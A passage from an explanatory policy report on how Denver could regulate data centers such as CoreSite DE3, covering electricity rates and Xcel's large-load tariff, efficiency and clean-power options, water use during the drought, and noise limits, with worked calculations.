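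The council wrote that restriction and could repeal it. It could also rezone the industrial land in GES, or bar data centers from any area that meets a set threshold for pollution and health risk. This threshold would protect other neighborhoods in the same position and be easier to defend than a list of specific neighborhoods. But someone would have to decide how to measure the risk and where to set the threshold, and owners of industrial land just inside a restricted area would have good reason to contest both decisions.

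## What could Denver require on electricity use, clean power and customers' bills?

Denver can influence how much electricity data centers use through its rules for buildings. It has much less say over customers' bills, because the state Public Utilities Commission (PUC) regulates what Xcel Energy charges. Keeping data centers away from homes does not change their electricity use or their neighbors' bills. As of early December 2026, the city had not formally proposed any energy rules for data centers.

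### How much electricity a data center uses

Most of a data center's electricity runs its computers, which turn almost all of it into heat. Much of the rest runs the fans, pumps and chillers that remove the heat. The usual measure of efficiency, power usage effectiveness (PUE), compares the whole building's use with the computers' use:

PUE = the facility's total electricity use ÷ its computers' electricity use

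A PUE of 1 means that all the electricity reaches the computers. At a PUE of 1.3, a data center uses another 0.3 units on cooling and other overhead for each unit that reaches the computers. Newer hyperscale data centers tend to have lower PUEs than older facilities, even though they use more electricity in total, according to *Data Center Impacts on the Environment, Public Health, and Energy Costs* (Vilonen, O'Connor and colleagues, 2026), a staff memo for Colorado's legislature.

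CoreSite DE3 has a capacity of 18 MW. If it drew that much for every hour of the year, it would use:

18 MW × 8,760 hours = 157,680 megawatt-hours

One hundred megawatts could power just over 105,000 Colorado households, according to *How Colorado Can Mandate Data Center Transparency* (2026) by the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy nonprofit. That figure implies that each household uses about 8.3 megawatt-hours a year.

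| | Power | Electricity in a year | Equivalent in Colorado homes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DE3 at full power | 18 MW | 157,680 MWh | 18,900 |
| DE3 at half power | 9 MW | 78,840 MWh | 9,450 |
| Full campus at full power | 66 MW | 578,160 MWh | 69,300 |
| Full campus at half power | 33 MW | 289,080 MWh | 34,650 |

The half-power rows are based on CoreSite's estimate of average use. But if the 18 MW covers only the computers, all these figures are too low. At a PUE of 1.3, for example, DE3 as a whole would draw 23.4 MW at full power.

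### What the city controls

The PUC has full authority over the rates and services of Colorado's investor-owned utilities, as Vilonen and colleagues explain. Xcel has to file every rate change with the commission, which also reviews the utility's plans for new infrastructure. Denver cannot set a higher electricity price for data centers or tell Xcel which power plants to run.

The PUC can overrule a local government that refuses to let a utility build. In April 2026, it authorized Xcel to run a section of a transmission line through Elbert County, which had denied the permits, and ordered the company to pay the county $2.5 million, according to the *Public Utilities Commission (PUC) Newsletter*. Denver might therefore be unable to block a power line that Xcel needs to serve a data center, even if it can refuse the data center itself.

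Denver can use its building code to set standards for how developers build and cool data centers. Federal law limits this power somewhat, because national efficiency standards for many kinds of cooling equipment generally override local ones. A performance standard for a whole building is probably easier to defend than one for a particular chiller.

#### Energize Denver

Denver already has energy performance rules for large buildings, called Energize Denver. Owners of buildings of 25,000 square feet or more must generally report their energy use each year and meet targets for energy use per square foot. All five Denver data centers that fill a whole building meet that size threshold, as does DE3. It is unclear how the targets treat data centers, and the working group needs to settle that before it recommends anything new.

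An electricity-use target per square foot does not suit data centers well. With about 170,000 square feet, DE3 would use roughly 930 kilowatt-hours per square foot a year at full power, or 460 at half power. An office building typically uses fewer than 20. A data center could not come close to an office's target, however efficient its cooling. A target set for data centers could be realistic, but a developer could still meet it by adding floor space instead of saving electricity.

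#### The franchise agreement

Denver also has a contract with Xcel, called a franchise agreement, that lets the company use city streets for its lines. The current 20-year agreement expires on 31 December 2026, according to the city's *City & County of Denver and Xcel Energy Partnership*. City leaders had hoped to put a new agreement to voters in 2025, but the council forced a delay, as Denverite's *It's too late to put Xcel on the Denver ballot this year* (2025) reported.

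In July 2026 the council voted 10-2 to put a new 20-year franchise agreement with Xcel on the November ballot. The deal would give the city more than $180 million a year in fees, savings on moving infrastructure and money for burying power lines, according to Colorado Politics' *Denver City Council sends Xcel franchise deal to voters* (2026). Voters approved the previous agreement by 75% to 25% in 2006. It is unclear whether they approved the new one.

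A franchise would be a weak way to regulate data centers because it does not set electricity rates. Together Colorado, a Denver group, opposed the new agreement with Xcel, arguing that it would not reduce energy costs, according to Construction Reporter's *Denver Voters to Determine City's Xcel Utility Franchise Agreement* (2026). If voters approved the agreement, its terms are largely fixed for 20 years. If they rejected it, the city could ask for terms on data centers in a new negotiation, but Xcel would have to agree to them.

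### Do data centers raise other customers' bills?

Data centers can raise or lower customers' bills, depending on what the utility has to build and who pays for it. Suppose a utility's plants and lines cost $100 million a year and its customers use 100 units of electricity, so the cost is $1 million per unit. A new data center then adds 10 units of demand.

- If the existing plants and lines can serve it, 110 units share the same $100 million. The cost per unit falls to about $910,000, and everybody benefits.
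- If the utility has to spend another $20 million a year on new plants and lines, 110 units share $120 million. The cost per unit rises to about $1.09 million, and existing customers pay 9% more.
- If the data center then closes, the original 100 units carry the whole $120 million, and customers pay 20% more than they did at the start.

Charging the data center directly for the extra $20 million would leave everyone else's bills unchanged, provided the data center stayed open long enough to finish paying.

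In practice, it is difficult to determine how much households pay for data centers or gain from them, according to Neuman (2026) in *AI data centers*. Vilonen and colleagues note that developers can submit the same project to several utilities at once, which may lead each utility to plan for demand that never comes. Contracts between utilities and data centers are also often confidential.

The clearest evidence that data centers raise costs comes from PJM, the grid operator for parts of the mid-Atlantic and Midwest, which has the country's highest concentration of them. Vilonen and colleagues cite PJM's independent market monitor, which found that data center growth was the main reason for high prices in the market that pays power plants to be available. Costs may not rise the same way in Colorado, because the PUC approves Xcel's rates directly and can try to assign the cost of a new plant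 to the customers who need it.

Xcel expects large customers to account for two-thirds of its new electricity demand, according to The Colorado Sun (2026). Xcel's plan before the PUC could add more than 6,000 MW of power plants, which would be the largest purchase the commission has ever approved. Data centers are one reason for the plan, along with electric cars, home heating, and oil and gas fields.

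Xcel asked in November 2025 for a rate increase that would add about $9.94 a month to an average household's bill. In its summary, the PUC does not attribute the increase to data centers, so the request is not evidence that they have already raised bills in Denver.

#### Xcel's proposal for large customers

Worried about data centers and rates, the PUC ordered Xcel to write a "large-load tariff", a set of prices and contract terms for very large customers. Xcel filed it on 2 April 2026. The company said the tariff would ensure that data centers "pay their own way", according to tEDmag's *Xcel Energy Proposes Tariff for Colorada Data Centers*.

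The proposal covers new or expanded customers that need 50 MW or more, and may also cover new customers that need 20 to 50 MW. These customers would pay for the transmission lines, substations and power plants needed to serve them. They would sign contracts of at least 15 years, with a minimum monthly payment and a charge for leaving early, according to the Colorado Public Utilities Commission.

The minimum payment matters because a utility has to build for a customer's maximum demand. If a data center reserves 60 MW and uses 30, income from the electricity it uses may not cover the cost of the equipment. The charge for leaving early is meant to keep other customers from having to pay for that equipment if the data center closes. It is harder to judge whether the proposed payments are high enough. *Answer Testimony of Courtney C. Fieldman* examined the minimum bill and the "take-or-pay" terms,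 under which a customer pays for an agreed amount of power whether or not it uses that power.

The Colorado Public Utilities Commission (PUC) suspended the tariff's start date to examine the proposal. Denver asked to join the case on 15 May, three days before the council passed the moratorium. The city was concerned that costs could shift to existing customers and that fast growth in demand could undermine its climate policies, according to the PUC's *Interim Commission Decision Establishing Parties* (2026). Some large businesses also raised the risk of cost shifts, including Climax Molybdenum, which runs two Colorado mines and is one of Xcel's largest customers.

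Two nonprofits, the Southwest Energy Efficiency Project and Rewiring America, joined the case seeking the strongest possible protections for households, according to Earthjustice's *Public Interest Groups Seek Intervention in Xcel Energy Data Center Tariff Proceeding*. The PUC wanted hearings to finish by 28 October. No ruling was public as of early December, and S&P Global reported that Xcel's Colorado decision was due in early 2027.

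#### Would data centers really pay their own way?

Xcel's claim describes what it wants the tariff to do. Both Xcel and consumer advocates warn that data centers could raise the average household's bill if nothing changes, according to The Denver Gazette's *Xcel moves to block data centers from sticking families with higher power*.

A dispute in Minnesota, where Xcel also operates, suggests that a law can require data centers to pay their full costs without settling how to calculate them. State law there requires very large customers to pay the full costs they create, and in May 2026 regulators approved safeguards for how Xcel serves them, according to the Minnesota Public Utilities Commission (2026). But when Xcel asked the regulators to approve a contract with Google, the attorney general's office warned that other customers could still face billions of dollars in costs and objected to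 how much of the contract Xcel had redacted as trade secrets (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison's office raises concerns about energy costs and transparency*). The office represents households and small businesses in such cases, so its warning is one side's argument and not a ruling.

Colorado also lets utilities offer temporary discounts, called "economic development rates," to attract large customers. A 2025 state law extended the maximum length of a discount to 25 years. When the PUC approved such rates for another utility, Black Hills, in April 2026, it attached protections against shifting costs to other customers. A data center that received a discount could still cover its own costs, but it would pay less toward the costs it shares with everyone else.

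The more immediate problem for Denver is that Xcel's proposal would leave out most of the city's data centers. At 18 MW, DE3 is below even the lower threshold of 20 MW. If that figure covers only its computers, any PUE above about 1.11 would put the whole building over 20 MW at full power. Even then, DE3 may not count as a new customer, because it is due to open before the PUC decides. CoreSite's two later buildings, at about 24 MW each, would fall in the range the tariff "may" cover. The full campus would pass 50 MW if the PUC counted its buildings together.

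Other utilities' tariffs now suit Denver even less. The average size at which they apply has risen sharply since early 2025, according to research described in *Large-load tariffs increasingly rely on upfront payments, exit fees, ramp schedules* (Martucci, 2026). Those tariffs are meant for hyperscale data centers, and Denver has no data centers of that kind.

DE3 alone is unlikely to change bills noticeably. Its 18 MW is about 0.3% of the 6,000 MW that Xcel may add. Denver customers have more at stake in the five hyperscale data centers that companies have proposed or begun building elsewhere in Colorado. Together, these could use about as much electricity as 84% of the state's households, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Any that connect to Xcel's system could affect bills in Denver, even if the city banned data centers.

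Western Resource Advocates, an environmental group, told the PUC that the Denver area has limited transmission capacity, so a large customer's costs depend on whether it is inside that area. This gives Denver a reason to argue for a lower threshold within the metro area, but it is unclear whether the city has done so. The working group could recommend a lower threshold, but its advice is due by May 2027, probably after the PUC has ruled.

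### Rules the city could write

Denver has better options for regulating the buildings themselves. Most of the ideas below come from people who want the state to act, and the city has proposed none of them.

#### Efficiency limits

The Federation of American Scientists recommends in *Standardize Data Center Development to Benefit Colorado Communities* (2026) that Colorado require data centers to be "clean, flexible, efficient, and beneficial". It wants a state law and considers local moratoriums a temporary approach that could deprive communities of the benefits of development. But Denver could probably set a maximum power usage effectiveness (PUE) for new data centers itself, through its building code or Energize Denver.

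If DE3 has 18 MW of computers, a limit that lowered its PUE from 1.4 to 1.2 would save 3.6 MW at full power, enough for about 3,800 homes, though the computers would still use 18 MW.

PUE can also get worse when a data center uses less electricity to do the same work. Suppose a building's computers use 18 MW and its overhead uses 3.6 MW, for a PUE of 1.2. If new computers do the same work with 12 MW and the overhead falls to 3 MW, the total drops from 21.6 MW to 15 MW, but the PUE rises to 1.25. The city would therefore need to track total electricity use too. It would also have to make allowances for a building's first few years, when it may be cooling large rooms with few computers in them. And it would have to consider water use, because some cooling systems save electricity by using more water.

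#### Renewable power

Denver would find it harder to require data centers to run on new renewable power, as one of the failed state bills would have done, than to limit their PUE, because the PUC regulates Xcel's power supply. The city could try to make buying renewable power a condition of a special permit, but a developer could argue that this intrudes on the PUC's authority.

The details of a clean power requirement would matter as much as Denver's legal authority to impose one. If a data center only has to match its electricity use with clean power over a year, it can buy extra solar power in summer and run on gas at night. Matching its use hour by hour is stricter and costs more.

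Rooftop solar would be easier to require through the building code, but it would supply very little of the power. If DE3's 170,000 square feet are spread evenly over three floors, its roof is about 57,000 square feet. Solar panels covering the whole roof would produce about 1 MW in full sun and, over a year, roughly 1% of the electricity the building would use at full power. Cooling equipment would probably take up some of the roof.

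Xcel argues that its whole system will get cleaner anyway. Best (2026) reports in *Can data center developers help Xcel Energy drive down emissions?* that Jack Ihle, an Xcel vice president, said the company could serve data centers and still meet its legal duty to cut emissions 80% by 2030. Xcel's tariff proposal includes a way for large customers to pay for carbon-free power, but data centers of DE3's size might not qualify. If Xcel is right, a city clean-power rule would achieve less than it seems to. Denver's filing with the PUC suggests the city is not confident that it is.

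#### Waste heat

At full power, DE3 would give off about 18 MW or more of heat. In principle, some of that heat could warm nearby buildings, such as the housing for older people next door. No group appears to have asked Denver to require such reuse. The residents' campaign wants developers to disclose how much heat their data centers produce, and the Federation of American Scientists wants temperature monitoring at data centers' boundaries.

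Denver could probably require new data centers to install the connections needed to send their waste heat to a heating network. Finding users for the heat would be harder. It is usually not hot enough to warm older buildings without a heat pump, the pipes are expensive, and few buildings need heating in summer. Requiring developers to study possible users before approval would cost them little, but requiring them to reuse the heat could force some to pay for a system with no customers.

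#### Cutting demand at peak hours

Utilities build some of their equipment for the few hours a year when demand is highest, such as very hot afternoons. A data center that uses less power in those hours can reduce the need for this equipment. If DE3 cut its 18 MW by a quarter for 50 hours, it would free up 4.5 MW of capacity but lose only 225 megawatt-hours, about 0.14% of the most it could use in a year.

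The Federation of American Scientists calls data centers that do this "flexible." But CoreSite rents space to dozens of companies and could not easily switch off their computers. It would have to rely on batteries, adjust its cooling or persuade customers to delay some of their work. The city would also have to prevent data centers from meeting the requirement by running diesel generators next to homes.

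Denver could make a plan for reducing peak demand a condition of a data center's permit. Xcel and the PUC would still control the payments to customers who cut back, and Xcel would have to tell those customers when to do so. The city's filing in the tariff case mentions incentives for flexible demand, and that case is a better place to create them than a zoning code.

#### Public reporting

The Federation of American Scientists wants Colorado data centers to report their electricity use. It blames a lack of monitoring and transparency for the public's loss of trust in the industry. Reporting is the easiest of these options for Denver to impose, because the city already requires it of large buildings. Denver could add separate figures for the computers, the PUE and the highest hourly demand, and publish them for each data center. It could also require reports from data centers in shared buildings.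 These make up most of the city's total, and their electricity use may otherwise be included in a landlord's figures without being listed separately.

The city would do better to get the data from owners than from Xcel. In the tariff case, Xcel cited privacy rules in asking the Colorado Public Utilities Commission (PUC) to withhold individual customers' demand forecasts and locations from most of the parties. Google supported the request, arguing that the information could help competitors. The PUC ruled that parties who do not compete with those customers could see this information, but only if they signed confidentiality agreements. Denver may therefore learn things in that case that it cannot share with residents.

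Google's objection is weaker against public reporting of past electricity use, because last year's total reveals less than a forecast about where a company plans to expand.

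## How much water do data centers use, and what could Denver require?

Most data centers that get their water from Denver Water, the city's water utility, use about 10,000 gallons a day each, roughly as much as 50 houses. CoreSite DE3 could use up to 230,000 gallons a day because it will cool its computers by evaporating water. Denver Water has one rule on how data centers use cooling water, and DE3 meets it. As of early December 2026, the city had not formally proposed any water rules of its own.

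### How cooling works

Every data center has to move heat from its computers to the air outside. In a typical evaporative system, this takes five steps:

1. Air or liquid picks up heat from the computers and passes it to a loop of chilled water.
2. A machine called a chiller transfers the heat to a second loop of water.
3. That water flows to a cooling tower, where fans blow air through it. Some of it evaporates, which cools the rest.
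4. The cooled water returns to the chiller to collect more heat.
5. Evaporation leaves minerals behind, so the operator regularly drains some of the water and replaces it.

The system therefore needs a constant supply of fresh water, even though it reuses its water, as the National Wildlife Federation's *Data Centers, Water, and the Strain on Local Resources* (2026) explains. Some data centers use a simpler method that works like a giant swamp cooler: water cools the air that circulates around the computers. This method works best in dry climates.

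An air-cooled system replaces the tower with fans that blow outside air over hot coils, much like a home air conditioner. It uses no water on site but usually needs more electricity, because the chiller has to release heat at a higher temperature. On a dry 95°F afternoon in Denver, evaporation can cool water to around 70°F, but dry coils cannot get below 95°F.

The "closed-loop" cooling that developers often promise doesn't necessarily save much water, according to *Water and Datacenters* (Bean 2026), a presentation by the environmental group Western Resource Advocates. In these systems, liquid circulates past the computers in a sealed pipe and has to cool down before it goes around again. If a cooling tower cools it, the building can use as much water as one with any other evaporative system.

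Some cooling systems spray water only in hot weather. According to Vilonen and colleagues, combining such a system with liquid cooling at the computers can keep both water and electricity use low. A newer design can therefore use less of both than an older one, but running it without any water would still take more electricity on hot days.

### What DE3's design means in gallons

The usual measure of water efficiency is water usage effectiveness (WUE):

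WUE = liters of water used on site ÷ kilowatt-hours used by the computers

A lower number is better. CoreSite says DE3 could use 230,000 gallons a day with its computers at their full 18 MW, which works out to about 2.0 liters per kilowatt-hour. Bean's presentation gives 0.4 as the limit in a failed Colorado bill, so that is a reasonable figure for a low-water design. At full power, DE3's computers would use about 157.7 million kilowatt-hours in a year:

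- Evaporative cooling: 157.7 million × 2.0 = 315 million liters a year, or about 228,000 gallons a day
- Low-water design: 157.7 million × 0.4 = 63 million liters a year, or about 46,000 gallons a day

The first result only reproduces CoreSite's own number, apart from rounding. The second means a low-water design could do the same computing with a fifth of the water. In an example from EPRI (2025), a research institute for the power industry, a 150 MW data center with a WUE of 0.36 uses 340,000 gallons a day. That is about one and a half times DE3's water use for more than eight times the power.

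CoreSite says about 75% of DE3's cooling water will evaporate. Cole asked Denver Water for the same percentage in *As Drought Deepens, Colorado Still Has No Rules*, and spokesperson Todd Hartman answered, "We don't know." CoreSite's figure is plausible. Evaporating a liter of water removes about 0.68 kilowatt-hours of heat, so removing one kilowatt-hour takes about 1.5 liters, which is 75% of 2.0 liters. The match suggests that DE3 is designed to remove nearly all its heat by evaporation.

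#### Maximum use and expected use

CoreSite expects DE3 to use an average of 115,000 gallons of water a day, and 230,000 at full load. Denver Water's estimate is slightly above that maximum, at 235,000. The table below compares CoreSite's figures with the 200 gallons a day used by a single-family home and the 180 million used by all Denver Water customers, both from Tingley (2026).

| | Gallons a day | Equivalent in homes | Share of Denver Water's total |
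|---|---|---|---|
| DE3, expected average | 115,000 | 575 | 0.06% |
| DE3, full load | 230,000 | 1,150 | 0.13% |
| All three buildings, full load | 805,000 | 4,025 | 0.45% |

The expected average is exactly half of the maximum, and CoreSite says its data centers generally use around half of the water they are designed for. The 115,000 figure may therefore be a rule of thumb rather than a forecast for this building. Water use will also vary by season. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (2026), a study of data centers and public water systems, found that data centers' water use is highly concentrated on the hottest days. Denver's lawns and gardens also need the most water on those days.

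Neither figure is a legal limit. Denver Water gives large new users a water budget and charges a penalty if they exceed it, but doesn't cut them off. It is unclear what DE3's budget is.

CoreSite argues that DE3's water use is modest. It points out that one peach grower in Palisade, in western Colorado, uses about 288,000 gallons a day, and that a bottling plant once proposed near Denver's airport would have used 3.4 million. But orchards don't need treated drinking water and are irrigated for only part of the year. The company also says that the evaporated water "returns to the natural water cycle". That is true but doesn't help Denver much, because the water may fall as rain hundreds of miles away, while water that goes down a drain can be treated and used again nearby.

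#### Why DE3 will use drinking water

Denver Water also sells recycled water, which is treated wastewater that parks, schools and the zoo use for irrigation. Cole reported that a connection would have eliminated DE3's need for drinking water. But CoreSite "elected not to cover the infrastructure costs" of extending the supply to the site, according to Hartman. Neither side appears to have published the price, so it is hard to tell whether the company turned down a reasonable offer.

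### How much data centers matter in the drought

DE3 is due to open during a severe drought. Denver Water's board declared a Stage 1 drought on 25 March 2026, its first since 2013, and set a goal of cutting total demand by 20% through April 2027. Customers had cut their use by only about 2% by midsummer, according to *Denver Water's 1.5 million customers are falling way short of drought-cutting goals* (Booth, 2026). In August the board banned lawn watering starting 1 October.

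The ban quickly cut average water use to 150 million gallons a day in the first few days of October, 24% less than in the last week of September (Denver Water, 2026). But reservoirs were only 67% full, compared with an average of 90% for that time of year. The utility's staff had projected that they could fall to 60% before the spring 2027 snowmelt, according to *Lawn Watering Ends in Denver on October 1* (Best, 2026).

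Data centers account for less than 1% of Denver Water's daily use, so they did not cause this shortage and banning them would not end it. Westword's *Data centers, golf courses and fountains* counts about 15 in the utility's service area, most of them using roughly 10,000 gallons a day. That count is far below the city's 46, and it may leave out data centers that share a building's water meter. If all 15 used 10,000 gallons a day, they would use 150,000 in total, so DE3 alone could use more than the rest combined on a busy day.

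A 20% cut from 180 million gallons a day would save 36 million gallons, and CoreSite's full campus would use only about 2% of that saving. A house that uses 200 gallons a day would save 40 gallons by cutting back 20%, so it would take 2,875 such houses to offset DE3's expected use on an average day. This helps explain why residents under watering restrictions object to the building.

Westword reported that data centers have to cut their water use by 20%, like everyone else. The main pressure on them is a drought surcharge of up to $2.20 per 1,000 gallons on use above a customer's winter average, which is too small to change how a data center cools its computers. Even if Denver Water applied that rate to all of DE3's projected water use, the surcharge would be about $7,600 a month. Electricity for DE3's computers would cost more than $500,000 a month at half power, assuming a price of 8 cents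 per kilowatt-hour.

### Who can set water rules

Voters created Denver Water's governing board in 1918, according to the utility's *Our Water Supply for a Thriving Region* (2025). The mayor appoints the board's members, but the utility operates separately from the rest of city government. The board gets its authority from the city charter, Denver's equivalent of a constitution, so the council probably can't rewrite Denver Water's operating rules through an ordinary ordinance.

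Denver Water already places several conditions on large users:

- They must reuse cooling water at least once before discharging it.
- New ones pay an upfront fee, called a system development charge, and receive a water budget.
- They pay a penalty if they exceed the budget. The utility puts the money toward more system capacity.
- They must follow its drought restrictions and pay its drought prices.

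Denver Water has no efficiency standard for data centers and does not restrict evaporative cooling. It could probably impose either requirement itself, since it already has a rule on cooling water. The city could set water requirements through its building and plumbing codes, or through a special permit for data centers if the council created one.

A city ordinance would apply only within Denver. Denver Water also supplies many suburbs, so a change to its rules could prevent developers from avoiding a strict city standard by moving a few miles and using the same reservoirs. Only the utility can decide where to extend recycled water or how to price water in a drought. It may be best for the city to regulate cooling equipment and for Denver Water to regulate supply, but they would need to agree on definitions and thresholds.

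### Rules Denver could adopt

Most of the options below come from advocacy groups, the failed state bill and rules elsewhere.

#### A limit on WUE

A WUE limit would let developers choose any cooling system that meets it. Bean favors this kind of performance standard in the presentation. DE3 is designed to use 2.0 liters per kilowatt-hour, five times the state bill's limit of 0.4.

An annual limit would still allow heavy water use on some days, so Denver would also need a limit on peak daily use. A data center could run without water for 80% of the year, use 2.0 liters per kilowatt-hour on the other 73 days and still average 0.4. If it were DE3's size, it could draw 230,000 gallons on each of those days, which would probably be in summer.

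A WUE limit also does not cap total use, because a building with twice as many computers can use twice as much water. It should come with a limit on power usage effectiveness (PUE), so that developers don't save water by wasting electricity.

#### A ban on evaporative cooling

A ban on evaporative cooling is simpler to enforce than a WUE limit, because inspectors can see what equipment a building has. Neighboring Aurora has banned it at future data centers, according to Sentinel Colorado's *Aurora bans evaporative cooling at future data centers* (2026). If Denver had done the same before CoreSite applied, the company would have had to use a different cooling system or build in another city.

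CoreSite argues that water cooling is more efficient and uses less power. Power plants use water too, so an air-cooled data center shifts some of its water use to them. The Colorado Sun reported that data centers' on-site water use in five Western states could grow by about 7 billion gallons a year by 2035, and that including power plants' water use would raise the figure to more than 29 billion.

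DE3 would probably still save water overall. If air cooling raised its PUE from 1.2 to 1.4, it would need another 3.6 MW at full power. Based on Vilonen and colleagues' national figures, generating electricity for data centers consumes roughly 4.5 liters of water per kilowatt-hour. At that rate, generating the extra power would consume about 103,000 gallons a day, less than half of the 230,000 saved on site. Xcel's water use per kilowatt-hour could be quite different, and it should fall as the company adds wind and solar power, which use almost no water.

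The extra electricity use is a drawback, though, and more fans can mean more noise. A ban would also rule out hybrid systems that evaporate water on only a few hot days, unless the city exempted them. A WUE limit combined with a peak limit would work better for those systems.

#### A ban on single-pass cooling

Single-pass cooling runs water through a building once and then sends it down the drain. New Hampshire prohibits it in new installations (N.H. Admin. Code, *Single-Pass Cooling Systems for ICI Water Users*). Denver Water already requires cooling water to be reused at least once, which has much the same effect, so a city ban would add little.

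Denver could instead require operators to reuse the water more times. If 75% of DE3's water evaporates and the operator drains the other 25% to the sewer, the minerals in the drained water reach about four times their original concentration. Raising that to six times would cut full-load use from 230,000 gallons a day to about 207,000, a saving of 10%. It wouldn't reduce the 172,500 gallons that evaporate each day, and the higher mineral concentration can leave scale on the equipment.

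#### Recycled water

*An empirical assessment of data center sites using reclaimed municipal wastewater* concludes that cooling with recycled water has much smaller environmental effects than cooling with water from other sources. AI Now Institute's *Require Submission of a Water-Conservation Plan* suggests requiring the largest users to meet at least half of their demand with recycled or conserved water. The threshold is an average of 100,000 gallons a day on at least five days a year, which DE3 would exceed if it used as much water as CoreSite expects.

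Phoenix's looser rule requires users of more than 500,000 gallons a day to get 30% of their water from recycled or conserved sources. DE3 would fall below that threshold even at full load, but the whole campus, at 805,000 gallons a day, would need about 240,000 gallons from those sources.

Recycled water would also make a data center less vulnerable to drought. Denver Water's *Board Resolution (#002-2026) for Stage 1 Drought Declaration* (2026) did not cut recycled water deliveries as long as enough reusable wastewater was available, and noted that this supply may be more abundant in drought years. But the supply is limited, and water that evaporates from a cooling tower is no longer available for other uses, such as irrigating parks. The city would also have to decide who pays for new pipes. Charging the developer would protect other customers, but it could effectively ban data centers at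 sites far from an existing recycled water line.

#### Drought cutbacks

A 20% cut is hard to apply to a new building because it has no past use to cut from. If Denver Water measured DE3's cut against the building's maximum of 230,000 gallons a day, DE3 could still use 184,000 gallons a day, 60% more than CoreSite expects it to use on average. Measuring the cut against expected use would be stricter, but it would give developers a reason to exaggerate their forecasts.

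The working group could recommend that each new data center submit a drought plan before it gets a permit. The plan could set gallon limits for each drought stage and explain how the operator would meet them, for example by switching to dry cooling. The operator would have to include the backup cooling in the original design, because adding it during a drought would be expensive.

#### Discharge standards

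At full load, about 57,500 gallons a day of DE3's cooling water would not evaporate, and most of it would presumably go to the sewer. Besides minerals, cooling water often contains chemicals that prevent corrosion and bacterial growth. Heat and contaminants in data center discharges can harm streams, according to the Water Foundation's *Water & Data Centers* (2026).

The regional sewage utility, Metro Water Recovery, already regulates industrial wastewater, so Denver may not need its own standard. The city could require developers to submit a discharge plan and test results. It would have to coordinate that requirement with any rule on reuse, because wastewater becomes more concentrated the more times the water is reused.

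#### Public reporting

In the "Good Neighbor" proposal they delivered in February, residents asked CoreSite for full transparency on water use, The Denver Gazette reported. The Federation of American Scientists' *Coloradans Should Require Data Center Measurements They Can Trust* calls for regular reports from every data center in the state, including existing ones. The Water Foundation wants companies to publish projected use, actual use and peak demand. Actual figures would show whether DE3's 115,000-gallon average was realistic, and peak figures would show how much water the data center uses on the hottest days.

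Reporting water use can matter a great deal where data centers use a large share of the supply. University of Colorado Boulder's *Thirst for Data* cites newly public records showing that Google's data centers accounted for nearly 40% of the water consumed in one small Oregon city in 2025. Denver's data centers use a far smaller share, but good records could help the city notice a problem early.

The AI Now Institute criticizes a California law that requires new data centers to estimate their water use but doesn't specify that the estimate must include cooling. Denver could avoid this omission by requiring each site to report its total metered water use, with cooling listed separately.

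Colorado's failed bill, SB26-102, originally required new data centers above 30 MW to report their annual water and energy use. At 18 MW, DE3 would have been too small to be covered on its own. Cole reports in *Colorado killed its only data center water bills* that Denver Water registered three lobbyists to monitor the bill but took no position on it. Hartman said the utility considered reporting "a positive step" but approached statewide policy on local matters "with great caution". He added that parts of the bill had nothing to do with water and that the utility would evaluate any new version in 2027.

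That caution is understandable in a utility that wants to keep control of its own rules, but Denver Water could support a local reporting requirement without giving the state any new power. It already meters its customers' use, so collecting the totals should cost little. Deciding how much detail to publish about individual customers would be harder.

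## What could Denver require on noise and diesel generators?

Cooling equipment makes most of a data center's everyday noise. Backup diesel generators run far less often, but they are louder and produce exhaust. Denver already limits how loud a data center can be at a neighbor's property, though the limits give little weight to low-pitched hum. A state permit controls generator exhaust at CoreSite DE3. As of early December 2026, the city had not formally proposed noise or generator rules for data centers.

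### Where the noise comes from

A data center's fans, pumps and chillers run day and night. Neighbors tend to complain more that the noise is constant than that it is loud, according to EESI, an environmental policy nonprofit. EESI also says air-cooled data centers tend to be noisier than water-cooled ones. DE3 will have five cooling towers, whose fans and falling water make noise.

Generators run during outages and tests. Large ones can reach 105 decibels, EESI reports, about as loud as a jet flying overhead.

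By July 2026, DE3's neighbors were reporting low-frequency generator noise, according to City Cast Denver's *The Data Center Being Built in Elyria-Swansea is Getting Loud* (2026). The noise probably came from tests. CoreSite's *DE3 Construction Update* (2026) had announced in late June that the company would briefly start each of its six generators and later run them for longer under load. The building was not yet open, so these reports are of little use for judging its cooling noise. A local science teacher is using a grant to study noise around the site. Any readings from before the opening would be valuable because nobody can collect them later.

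### How decibels add up

Decibels are logarithmic, so two 60-decibel machines together produce 63 decibels, not 120. Two formulas cover most of what a neighbor needs to know:

Several equal sources = level of one source + 10 × log₁₀(number of sources)

Drop with distance = 20 × log₁₀(far distance ÷ near distance)

Ten equally loud sources together are 10 decibels louder than one, which most people hear as roughly twice as loud. Sound from a single point falls by about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles.

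If a data center has ten identical cooling units that each produce 60 dBA (decibels weighted to match human hearing) at 75 feet, together they produce 70 dBA at that distance. Denver's usual limits for homes are 55 dBA by day and 50 dBA at night.

| Home's distance | Ten units together | Against the day limit | Against the night limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 feet | 64 dBA | 9 over | 14 over |
| 600 feet | 52 dBA | 3 under | 2 over |

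The noise at the more distant home is within the limit until 10 p.m. and over it afterward, because the night limit is lower. The home would have to be 750 feet away for distance alone to bring the noise within the night limit. Switching off half the units would lower the noise by only 3 decibels.

The 60 dBA figure is hypothetical, and real sites are more complicated. Walls block some sound and reflect some, weather can carry it farther, and at close range, sound from a long row of units fades more slowly than sound from a single point. But the example shows why DE3's neighbors are worried. A speaker quoted by Bucket List Community News said the building was 75 feet from a nursing home under construction and within 150 feet of affordable housing and a clinic. The cooling towers may be farther away.

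### What Denver's noise code covers

Denver has had a noise ordinance since 1973. In February 2025 the council voted 12-1 to update it for the first time in nearly two decades, Denver7 reported. The current residential limits come from the Denver Department of Public Health and Environment's *Noise Program* page. The other limits come from a Westword report published before the update, but the city does not list them among the update's key changes.

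| Type of land | 7 a.m. to 10 p.m. | 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. |
|---|---|---|
| Residential | 55 dBA | 50 dBA |
| Commercial | 65 dBA | 60 dBA |
| Public | 75 dBA | 70 dBA |
| Industrial | 80 dBA | 75 dBA |

The code applies to noise that enters another property. That wording suggests that the limit depends on the land receiving the noise, so CoreSite would have to meet the residential limits at a neighboring home even though its own land is industrial. It is unclear how the code treats homes on land not zoned residential, which could change the limit by 25 decibels. In the example above, 64 dBA at 150 feet would exceed the residential limits but easily meet the industrial ones.

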